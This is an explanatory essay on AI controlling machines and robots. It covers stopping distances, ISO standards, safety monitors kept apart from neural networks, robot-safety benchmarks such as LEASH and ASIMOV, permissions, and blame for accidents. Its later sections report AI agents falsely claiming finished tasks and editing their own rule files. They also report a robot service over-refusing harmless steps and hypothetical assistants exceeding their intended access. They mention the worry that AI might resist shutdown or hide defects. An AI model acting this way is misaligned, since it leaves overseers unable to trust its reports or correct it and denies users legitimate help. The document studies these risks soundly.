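A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second (roughly walking speed) that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in 1.08 metres. It travels 0.36 metres before braking and 0.72 metres while braking. If it instead relies on a person who takes 1.5 seconds to press a stop button, it needs 2.52 metres. The table adds two other cases.

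| Who or what triggers the stop | Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Scanner, on a slippery floor | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Person at a stop button | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.52 |
| Scanner, at reduced speed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.14 |

If the software assumes braking of 2 metres per second squared, twice the true value, it calculates a stopping distance of 0.72 metres and starts to react only when the person is that close. The robot travels 0.36 metres before the brakes engage, which leaves 0.36 metres for braking. Its speed on impact is the square root of 1.2² − 2 × 1 × 0.36, or about 0.85 metres per second, 70 per cent of its original speed. The wrong braking value causes the collision even though the scanner detected the person and the brakes worked. A similar error causes one of the hypothetical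 accidents in *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

The formula also assumes that the person stands still. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.2 metres per second, and a worker walking towards it at the same speed covers 1.8 metres in that time. To have stopped by the time they meet, the robot has to react when she is 2.88 metres away. If she steps out from behind a shelf 0.6 metres ahead, it will hit her at nearly 1 metre per second, even if every component works perfectly. Only a lower speed would help, and at 0.8 metres per second the robot could stop in 0.56 metres. Someone therefore has to set a speed limit in advance for the areas near the ends of shelves.

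### Why the safety function is kept apart from the AI

Nesti and colleagues treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. A network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when its input is unlike its training data. Its answers can also arrive late, because the hardware and software that run it are built for average speed and don't guarantee a maximum response time. It also usually depends on large amounts of third-party code, which gives attackers many ways in.

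The rover's computer is split into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one, which has internet access. The monitor, the backup controller and the connection to the motors are in the other, which has no internet access. If the neural network crashes or an attacker takes it over, it can send bad commands, but it cannot change the zones or reach the motors directly.

A second copy of the AI would not give the same protection. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, duplicated systems can share design faults, which are common in components that learn. Suppose two detectors each miss a person one time in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss her one time in a million. If a tenth of each detector's errors have a shared cause, such as a posture missing from the training data of both, they both miss her about one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Engineers reduce shared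 errors by combining different methods or different kinds of sensor.

Separation also simplifies the safety case. To show that the robot will stop in time, engineers need to verify the scanner, the stopping rule and the brakes, but they do not have to predict every command the AI might give. The developer can retrain the AI without repeating that work, provided the robot's weight, top speed and brakes stay the same.

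### What the machine-safety standards demand

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by *performance level* (PL), from PL a, the least reliable, to PL e. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to work when someone needs it. PL d allows, on average, fewer than one in a million operating hours. For a robot that runs around the clock, that is less than one failure every 114 years or so, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots could have nearly nine a year. A failure injures someone only if a person gets in the robot's way before anyone finds the fault.

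ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including warehouse robots, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots such as mechanical arms. The table shows some of their requirements, taken from TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

| Machine | Safety function | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck | Detecting people in its path | PL d |
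| Driverless truck | Controlling the brakes | PL d |
| Driverless truck | Controlling the parking brake | PL b |
| Industrial robot | Protective stop | PL d |
| Industrial robot | Limiting reduced speed to 0.25 m/s | PL d |
| Industrial robot | Emergency stop | PL c |

For industrial robots, a stop that a person triggers by pressing a button has a lower default safety level than an automatic stop. This makes sense if the button is a backup, since the automatic stop has to protect people whom nobody is watching.

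The truck standard, ISO 3691-4, requires a truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, so the manufacturer has to assess detection and braking together. An older European standard required only that the detector send a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. Where a truck must mute its detection of people, for example in a marked zone with enough clearance, ISO 3691-4 limits its speed to 0.3 metres per second. But TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach a truck, or step sideways into its path, among the standard's limitations. Protecting a worker who steps out from behind a shelf is therefore largely the responsibility of whoever lays out the warehouse.

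The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives designers more freedom than the previous one, which generally required PL d and a particular hardware structure for safety-related control functions. Designers can now use a default level for each function or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controls manufacturer KEBA, mentions another option, a numerical limit of 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours. The EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard in September 2026, so authorities there presume that robots built to it meet the essential safety requirements it covers.

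A performance level measures how dependably a function does what its designers specified, so a stop rated PL d that uses the wrong braking figure will start too late every time. The standards also give little guidance to designers who want AI to perform the safety function itself, for example by recognising people in camera images. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem by using the camera only for the neural network and laser distances for the monitor, since software can process those distances without a learned component.

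### The guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance that applies similar ideas to power stations, waterworks and factories. The agencies argue that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety because humans make the tools that provide oversight and failsafes, and AI tools are no different. Installing an AI system therefore does not relieve a plant's owner of the duty to decide what happens when the system fails.

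The agencies want owners to set thresholds for safe behaviour and decide when a process will return to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend planning how staff can bypass or replace the AI, and logging its decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If an AI system changes the control logic itself, owners should add points where a person must intervene. This fits the agencies' advice against letting large language models make safety decisions, because a model that could rewrite the limits would no longer be subject to them.

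The agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards are mostly written for office systems. Connecting AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail, and attackers may manipulate the AI to get around safety measures. The agencies recommend defining everyone's role in advance to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident, but they let each owner choose the thresholds.

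Manual control is a safe fallback only if staff can still run the process by hand. If they have not practised for a year, conventional automation may be a better fallback.

### Where safety functions fail

Isolating the monitor's software from the neural network doesn't protect against a bad reading if both depend on the same sensor. On the Pisa rover, both get their distances from the laser scanner. If a film of dust made the scanner miss a dark obstacle, the network would steer towards it and the monitor would detect nothing in its zones. A designer can add a second type of sensor, or have the machine stop when readings become implausible, for example when the distance to a wall doesn't change while the robot is moving. Even with these measures, the scanner has to be cleaned, and neglect of this task causes another of METI's hypothetical accidents.

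Safety functions also cover only the hazards that somebody listed. The final draft of the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the significant hazards in its annex, during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes additional hazards from sources such as extreme climates, strong magnetic fields and loads of acid or molten metal. A change that seems harmless can also create a hazard. The rover's software ignores everything above half a metre, so a rover carrying a tall box could drive the box into the edge of a table without triggering a stop. Other hazards depend on what an object or instruction means, and limits on distance or speed cannot detect them.

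Some machines have no state that is safe in every situation. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as in the San Francisco robotaxi accident that Yang and colleagues cite. The problem is harder for a hospital pump that delivers a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure, because both an overdose and an interruption can kill. The best option may be for the pump to hold the last confirmed dose and sound an alarm, but the patient then depends on how quickly a nurse arrives.

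Finally, people disable safeguards that get in their way. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) describes a German survey of about 840 workplace safety specialists, conducted from 2019 to 2022, which suggested that staff tamper with the protective devices on more than a quarter of machines. The specialists estimated that tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, and said that managers mostly tolerate it. These figures are rough because they rest on the specialists' opinions, not on inspections. DGUV reports that a 2006 study found staff bypassed over a third of safeguards on metalworking machines. The two results do not show a trend, because the first counts machines in general and the second counts safeguards in a single industry.

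People often defeat safeguards for practical reasons. KANBrief (2012) explains that many machines cannot be set up or checked for faults safely, so staff cannot do these jobs with the safeguards on. Even where a safe way exists, people defeat safeguards that block their view or slow their work. For example, a warehouse robot that stops whenever someone comes within 2.88 metres would stop for almost everyone who walked past it in a 3-metre aisle, and a shift manager with lorries waiting would soon look for a way to shrink the zone. ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise such motives. In the Pisa corridor, which was only two metres wide, Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops. They could justify the reduced protection at the sides because the neural network normally drove at no more than 1 metre per second.

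### Limits as human decisions

People chose every limit described here, so whether a robot stops can depend on a decision they made years earlier. The Pisa researchers set the rover's speed caps by experiment, because its wheels slid on the smooth floor. They also set the threshold for returning control of the pole to the neural network at 0.1. Committees agreed on a limit of 0.3 metres per second for trucks with muted detection. A designer who departs from a default performance level has to document the reasons. According to METI, companies that use warehouse robots customise the robots' speed and other parameters after assessing the risks on their own premises.

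An engineer who chooses a stopping distance at design time can measure the brakes, test the result and ask a colleague to check it, none of which a supervisor can do in half a second. But she has to decide for a class of situations without seeing the one in which someone gets hurt. Her choice also stays in force after the facts behind it have changed, unless someone is assigned to review it.

At the pumping station, the float switch trips with 100 cubic metres of room left because somebody assumed that pump 3 restarts in two minutes. Suppose the utility later fits a gentler motor starter to reduce wear, and a restart then takes four minutes. In the next cloudburst, the switch will still trip after 4 minutes 40 seconds, as specified, but the basin will overflow 40 seconds before the pump is running.

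## General-purpose models operating devices and robots

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can operate whatever equipment people connect to it. It takes requests in ordinary language, combines information from many sources and produces plans that nobody listed beforehand. Google's data-centre controller and the one at Yokkaichi, by contrast, each had one job and a fixed set of equipment to adjust. A float switch also has one job, and it works because somebody could identify the hazard, too much water in the basin, in advance.

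### From a sentence to a device command

Suppose a man tells the assistant on his phone at nine in the evening, "My bedroom is stuffy. Cool it down by eleven, but quietly." An ordinary program sends the language model his words, the latest readings from his devices and a list of functions the model may call, each with a short description. The bedroom is 26°C, the air outside is 17°C, the forecast is dry, and the window is shut. One function sets how far a motorised window opens.

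Because the air conditioner is loud, the model plans to open the window now and check the temperature at half past ten. It then outputs a function call, a short structured text that specifies the window function, the bedroom and an opening of 40 per cent. The program checks that the function exists and that 40 per cent is a permitted value, then sends the command over the home network. The motor opens the window and a sensor reports the new position. The program passes this to the model as text, and the model can then reply to the man or make another call.

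The model only produces text, so a developer can set limits or require a confirmation in the program between the model and the motor. But a window that is 40 per cent open is within the limits, and it would make it easier for burglars to get in if the bedroom is on the ground floor and the man goes out at ten.

### From a sentence to a movement

A robot's arms and hands must make many coordinated movements, whereas a motorised window can be set with one number. A *vision-language-action model* produces these movements from camera images and words. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind model of this kind controlled the whole body of a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, from its feet to its fingers. Told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps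 to the shelves and put it in the bin.

For longer jobs, DeepMind adds a planning model that breaks a request into steps, calls the movement model for each one, and uses the video to judge when to start the next. These calls work like the call to the window. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the planner used navigation and arm functions to make Spot, a four-legged robot, fetch popcorn.

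Judging how far a task has progressed is still difficult. The planner sorted video frames into five bands, from barely started to nearly finished, and was right 57.4 per cent of the time, more often than any other model in DeepMind's comparison. It was better at finding a particular moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot that pours 50 millilitres a second and stops that late would pour 48 millilitres too much.

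The chance of an error grows with the length of a task. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a task takes 200 decisions and the models get each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they will get all 200 right in only 13 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per decision, the figure is 82 per cent. Robots can do better by repeating steps that fail, but only if the planner detects the failure.

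*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, lists the success rates from DeepMind's charts. Apollo 2 succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, and 46 per cent of attempts to pick objects up from the floor. The planner scored 74 per cent when a person operating the robot remotely carried out its instructions, and 60 per cent when the movement model did. Utomo suggests that the person recovers from bad grips and fills in what the instructions leave out. If so, the planner benefits from human judgement even when the person is only supposed to supply the movements.

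### Hazards that depend on meaning

Suppose a home robot puts away the shopping and stores a leaking bottle of bleach beside the rice. The arm moves slowly, grips gently and comes near nobody, so nothing triggers a protective stop. A distance sensor cannot distinguish a bottle of bleach from a bottle of vinegar.

*Semantic safety* concerns hazards of this kind. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a DeepMind report, describes it as respecting the innumerable common-sense constraints of places where people live and work. Nobody could write down all of these constraints. Building managers at the Trane sites had trouble stating 83 limits for a single cooling system, and far more can go wrong in a kitchen.

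A designer could add a rule that bleach must stay half a metre from food, but enforcing it takes a learned component that can recognise bleach and food. The designers of the Pisa rover's monitor avoided such a component by using only distances.

Some relevant facts are not visible. A pan may still be hot, or someone may have mentioned an allergy an hour ago. A robot that serves food therefore needs to combine what its cameras show with what people have told it.

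### Benchmarks for robot safety

DeepMind has published a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV to test models for these abilities. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that tests whether models can judge the risk of injury in a described situation, respect the limits of a particular robot body, and notice danger as it develops in a video. Models did better with text than with images and video, and they often failed to respect the robot's limits. Small models and those given little time to compute typically did worse. These weaknesses matter for robots, which have to work from video, act within their physical limits, and respond quickly.

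The newest version, *ASIMOV-Agentic* (July 2026), tests the planner's choices. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner should refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person is too close, withhold tasks from the movement model that it probably cannot do, and ask a human about unclear instructions. The launch post gives no scores for this version.

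DeepMind published scores on two other safety tests, which Utomo also lists. The planner followed safety instructions in 97.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.2 per cent for the version released in April 2026. It scored 93.0 per cent on detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1 per cent. If every error were a missed person and someone came that close ten times a day, the planner would miss someone about five times a week. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so the robot still needs a separate protective stop.

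A deployer who tests a model only as a chatbot would greatly overestimate how often it will refuse harmful instructions when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports pooled results for seven leading models in simulation. The models refused 73 per cent of harmful robot instructions given as text requests. They refused 25 per cent when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18 to 19 per cent when they commanded its movements directly.

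*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test so far of general-purpose models that control a robot arm, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm. Some requests were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. In other tasks, the request was harmless but the obvious way to carry it out was not, as when a laptop stood between a cup of water and its coaster. Some hazards appeared partway through, as when a cat jumped into a laundry basket while the robot was lifting a dumbbell to put in it. Other tasks depended on something the robot had learned earlier. The last group covered text from outsiders, which can steer an assistant connected to devices.

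The researchers counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or could have, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. They ran each simulated task three times and each real task once. The table shows harm rates with and without their proposed safeguard, which is also named LEASH.

| Model | Simulation, without and with safeguard | Real arm, harmful runs out of 13, without and with safeguard |
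|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

Nearly every task contained a trap, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models would perform on an ordinary day in a kitchen. Without the safeguard, the models did worst when the request was harmless but the obvious way to do it was dangerous. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the phone into the water and put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy.

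Some of the harm came from how the robot moved rather than from what the task meant. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and its own camera, and the researchers kept GPT-6 Luna off the real arm because it had moved unpredictably in early trials. A robot still needs ordinary limits on force and workspace, even if the model controlling it can reason about hazards such as bleach.

### A second model as the check

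LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy and adds three checks by a separate model that sees the camera images. The first check covers the request as a whole. The second covers each proposed action, and the third covers steps that may be irreversible, at present opening the gripper and pouring, just before they happen. Each time, the checking model gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, and the software allows the step only if

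*s* > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that people set for that check. If the second or third check rejects a step, the planner must find another way or give up. In the laptop task, it then took the cup around the laptop instead of over it.

The third check exists because a situation can change during a long movement. For example, a plan to release a cup may be safe when the movement begins but unsafe by the time the gripper is about to open.

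The safeguard was at first almost too slow to use. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed at least ten checks, so checking would have added more than three minutes to runs that averaged about four minutes. The researchers switched to a model that outputs only scores or choices, and the safeguard then added less than 2 per cent to the running time.

The results are encouraging but rest on few real runs. A robot that caused harm in 20 per cent of such tasks would still complete 13 of them without harm about one time in 18. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the safety policy, so the policy may fit these hazards better than those of an unfamiliar home. Unlike a float switch, the checking model is itself a learned system, and nobody has established its failure rate.

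Too much caution is also a failure. With the safeguard, the four best models on the real arm each safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, all except moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing a person a small knife. Two of the models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, caused no harm in a smaller set of simulated tasks but safely completed only 28 per cent of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not put down a plate.

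### Robots in homes, and the people who operate them

Home robots depend heavily on people. NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, went on presale in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot that month and did not see it complete any task by itself, because a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. In an early press trial described in smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Because a person was controlling it, better AI alone would not have solved those problems.

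1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, predicted that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. In July, Vargas wrote in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that NEO had capable new hands but still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator's control. The Czech account, however, says the first owners get a robot that does basic chores on its own, with cooking blocked at first. For anything the robot has not learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, also tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation.

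During such a session, a person chooses NEO's movements, so the robot takes no autonomous action. The owner has to schedule the session and let the operator connect, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected. The owner can also mark rooms as off limits, but this keeps the robot out at all times, so it will never clean a bathroom that the owner wants to hide from strangers.

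1X uses these sessions to train NEO's AI, so the AI should come to do more of the work. A household may then not know which chores a person did and which the AI did. If a glass breaks, the owner would need a log to find out which of them was controlling the robot.

NEO's physical design limits some of the damage it could do. It weighs 30 kilograms, has a soft body, and moves by synthetic tendons that restrict how much force it can exert by accident. Other humanoids may be more dangerous. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

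The robot may also come to control the home's other connected devices. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that would sit on a mantelpiece and run them.

### Faults that spread between devices

When several devices rely on the same information, one false reading can trigger them all. Suppose an insect crawls into a smoke detector while a family is on holiday. The assistant follows a sensible fire plan and unlocks the front door for the fire brigade, raises the blinds, turns on the lights and shuts off the ventilation. The mother checks her phone and sees four devices responding to a fire, which looks like strong evidence even though all four are responding to the same false reading.

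The family could let a single detector turn on the lights and send an alert, but require a second sensor or a person's confirmation before the door unlocks. That rule suits an empty house, but if someone who cannot get up is asleep inside, waiting for confirmation could be worse than unlocking the door on a false alarm.

Automations can also conflict even when every device works correctly. For example, someone asks the assistant in March to keep the bedroom above 22°C, and it creates a rule for the heater. In June, someone else asks it to keep the room below 21°C, and it creates a rule for the air conditioner without deleting the first. Between 21 and 22°C, both machines run. If the heater gives off 2 kilowatts and the air conditioner uses 0.6 kilowatts to remove that heat, they waste about 21 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour night. Because the temperature stays pleasant, the occupants may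 not notice the problem until the electricity bill arrives.

A simple program could catch this by comparing each new rule with the stored ones, since forty rules make only 780 pairs. It would miss the conflict between a rule to air the house at noon and a rule to keep it secure while everyone is out, because detecting that conflict requires knowing that an open window makes a house less secure. A language model might detect it, which is a reason to have one review the rules even in a home where it is not allowed to operate anything.

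False reports can also spread faults. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts and broad control of their own computers, but no physical devices. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not. If an assistant reports that the back door is locked when the bolt is jammed, the alarm system may arm itself and the owner may go to bed. The other devices should rely on a sensor in the lock rather than the assistant's report.

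### What wider autonomy could offer

The safest assistant by these measures would ask before every action, but many people would get little use from it. Someone who cannot use her arms may want a robot to open the curtains, pick up a dropped phone and bring her a drink. If speaking is slow and tiring for her, ten confirmations an hour are a serious burden. She may even need a carer to answer them, though she wanted the robot so she could rely less on carers.

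An autonomous robot would also spare her from having a stranger see her bedroom. A human operator reduces the privacy of someone who needs help with washing or dressing, even though people usually argue that the operator protects her from the machine.

Excessive caution would affect such people more than others. A person with weak hands needs the robot to work close to her and pass her things. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, most of the better models failed at this when the object was a knife. The makers' terms are another obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, that could exclude a robot that carries a glass of water to a disabled person.

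At night, if a robot can't act autonomously, often nothing gets done. A robot that can refill a water glass at three in the morning is more useful than one whose operator must be booked. The case for autonomy is perhaps clearest in dangerous places. If a robot inspects a leaking tank with nobody nearby, its mistakes may destroy equipment, whereas a person sent instead could die. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the model suits hazardous environments because users can redirect it in plain language. This is the maker's own claim, and redirection helps only if the connection holds and there is time to speak. A wrong move at the tank could also endanger people far away, so having nobody near the robot isn't enough to justify full autonomy.

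### Devices, confirmations and who may change the rules

Somebody still decides which devices an assistant can access. A useful permission covers a function rather than a whole device. For example, an assistant might be allowed to lock the front door but not unlock it, and to turn the oven off but not on. Permission can also be temporary. Under LEASH, the planner has no standing permission to move the robot, and each approval covers only the current task, action or irreversible step. A householder could similarly allow an assistant to unlock the door only during the ten minutes when she expects a delivery.

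In practice, an agent's permissions are often much broader than its task requires. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in companies and surveyed 370 executives. They found that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. An interviewee in healthcare explained that someone without access to patient records can get them by using the agent of a colleague who has access.

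The same can happen with machines. Suppose a pumping station's engineer sets up an assistant to answer questions about the pumps and uses her own login to connect it to them. The assistant only needs to read data, but her login also lets it trip the breakers. If someone in the finance department then asks it to "get the electricity bill down this month", it could stop a pump to do so.

One of the practitioners said that if an agent is going to change settings on machinery, "there has to be a human validation". Others feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company. Ten interviews can show what practitioners worry about, but not how often those problems occur.

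Taken literally, the demand would forbid Google's cooling controller, and people asked to approve each of its changes would soon get approval fatigue. But that controller had a fixed task, limits set by operators, and a track record at the sites it ran. A general-purpose agent newly connected to a machine has none of these. It would be reasonable to require human approval for every change at first, and later only for changes beyond agreed limits. The executives in the survey seem to want automatic limits too, since 80 per cent rated safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical.

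*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates a model under test conditions but does not address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a given site. The same robot arm might be free to move cups in an office kitchen but need approval in a nursery. Even if the model scores well, someone who knows the site has to decide what the robot may do there and review that decision when the robot gets new software.

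In many homes, whoever set up the account can change the rules about which actions need confirmation. That may be a landlord, a former partner or an adult child living in another city. The person who lives with the devices may have no say in whether the door can unlock without confirmation. A household can deal with this by requiring two people to agree before anyone relaxes a rule, while letting any resident tighten one.

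The assistant should not be able to change the rules that limit its actions. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agents could edit the files that contained their own operating instructions. If a rule such as "ask before unlocking the door" exists only in such a file, the agent can delete it while doing another task. If the lock's own controller enforces the rule instead, only someone with access to the lock's settings can change it.

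## Who is morally responsible when nobody chose the action

Rules built into a device can determine what an AI system may do, but they don't settle who is to blame when the system follows them and still causes harm. On the stormy night at the pumping station, the model misread a loose sensor and stopped pump 3, and cellars flooded while the engineer slept. Nobody had decided to stop a pump in a storm, although several people had made decisions that led to the flood, such as connecting the model to the breakers.

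### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harms for which nobody is to blame. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual states how the machine will behave, so an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
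3. A learning machine changes its own rules during operation, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. If it burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive miss a meeting by leaving him waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Better programming could not remove all such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error.

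Matthias also considers having an expert check a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and if one were available, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, a utility may let a model operate the breakers at night because it wants no engineer on duty.

An accident without a culprit creates a responsibility gap only if it seems that someone should be blamed. There is no such gap if a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Matthias says nobody is responsible in that case and society bears the loss.

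People cannot close the gap by blaming the machine. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI system has no career to lose and that prison cannot deter it. An operator deciding whether to hide a fault knows that she may lose her job, which can influence her choice. Retraining a model after an accident alters the product but does not give it a personal stake in its next decision. DeBardeleben warns that a system designed to have one might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

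### Control and foresight in a closed loop

Matthias's argument is strongest if responsibility requires control at the moment of the harm, when the engineer was asleep. But people often trace blame further back. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but he chose to drink and then to drive. At the station, a manager chose to leave the night shift without an engineer, and somebody allowed the model to stop a pump at an estimated failure risk of 60 per cent. They controlled whether the model could cause a flood, though not what it did that night.

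The same applies to foresight. Suppose the model wrongly stops a pump once in every 10,000 predictions. It makes 240 predictions an hour, so in 100 hours of heavy rain a year it would make two or three false stops. Nobody could predict which pump would stop or when, but anyone who knew the error rate could expect false stops during storms. Whether that is enough for blame depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm, and Matthias's argument works only if the foresight must be very precise.

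In a footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate question. He also thinks that society cannot realistically give up learning machines. An individual deployer, however, often can. Many data-centre operators would not let an AI control their equipment, and the utility could have kept its model in an advisory role.

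Not every closed loop contains a machine that keeps learning. If the pump model stays fixed after training, engineers can replay old storms to see what it would do. The argument is stronger for the AI in the two Trane trials, which kept learning and experimenting while it ran the cooling. Even in those trials, people chose how much it could experiment and which tests a new version had to pass.

Safety functions restore some of the control that Matthias thinks people have lost. A manual cannot list every command a learning system will give, but it can state that a float switch will restart the pump at a set water level. An operator who relies on that statement knows when the pump will restart, even without knowing what the model will command.

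Some cases still fit the argument. Suppose the developer had tested the model on loose sensors, the technician had followed the instructions, and the manager had relied on a sound safety review, but an unusual combination of rain and vibration led to the flood despite these precautions. Then nobody would deserve blame. Some would call this a responsibility gap and others bad luck, and the difference may depend mainly on how much the machine's action resembles a decision.

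### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a *moral crumple zone*, a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators although their instruments had misled them.

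Longo expects the same with drone swarms unless organisations assign responsibility to explicit roles. Oversight requirements appear to operators as prompts on a screen, which can leave them formally responsible but with no practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

The pumping station could easily create a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. If the rota names an engineer as supervisor but she is on call too far away to arrive in time, an investigator will still find her listed as the supervisor during the flood. Blaming her would be unfair, and it would leave the rota unchanged for the next storm.

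The parties may even disagree about whether a person made the decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth over an AI tool called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If they did, whether the reviewers deserve the blame for wrong denials depends on how much time, information and freedom they had.

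A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves blame but the public wants a culprit, the person named in the log is the easiest to find.

### How observers share out blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

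The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries may therefore be poor at setting safety standards for them. In practice, the system and the person supervising it often both err, the system by misreading the road and the person by failing to correct it.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent a crash, but still blamed the driver most. This finding is close to what Elish described and suggests that telling people about slow takeovers may not be enough to change whom they blame.

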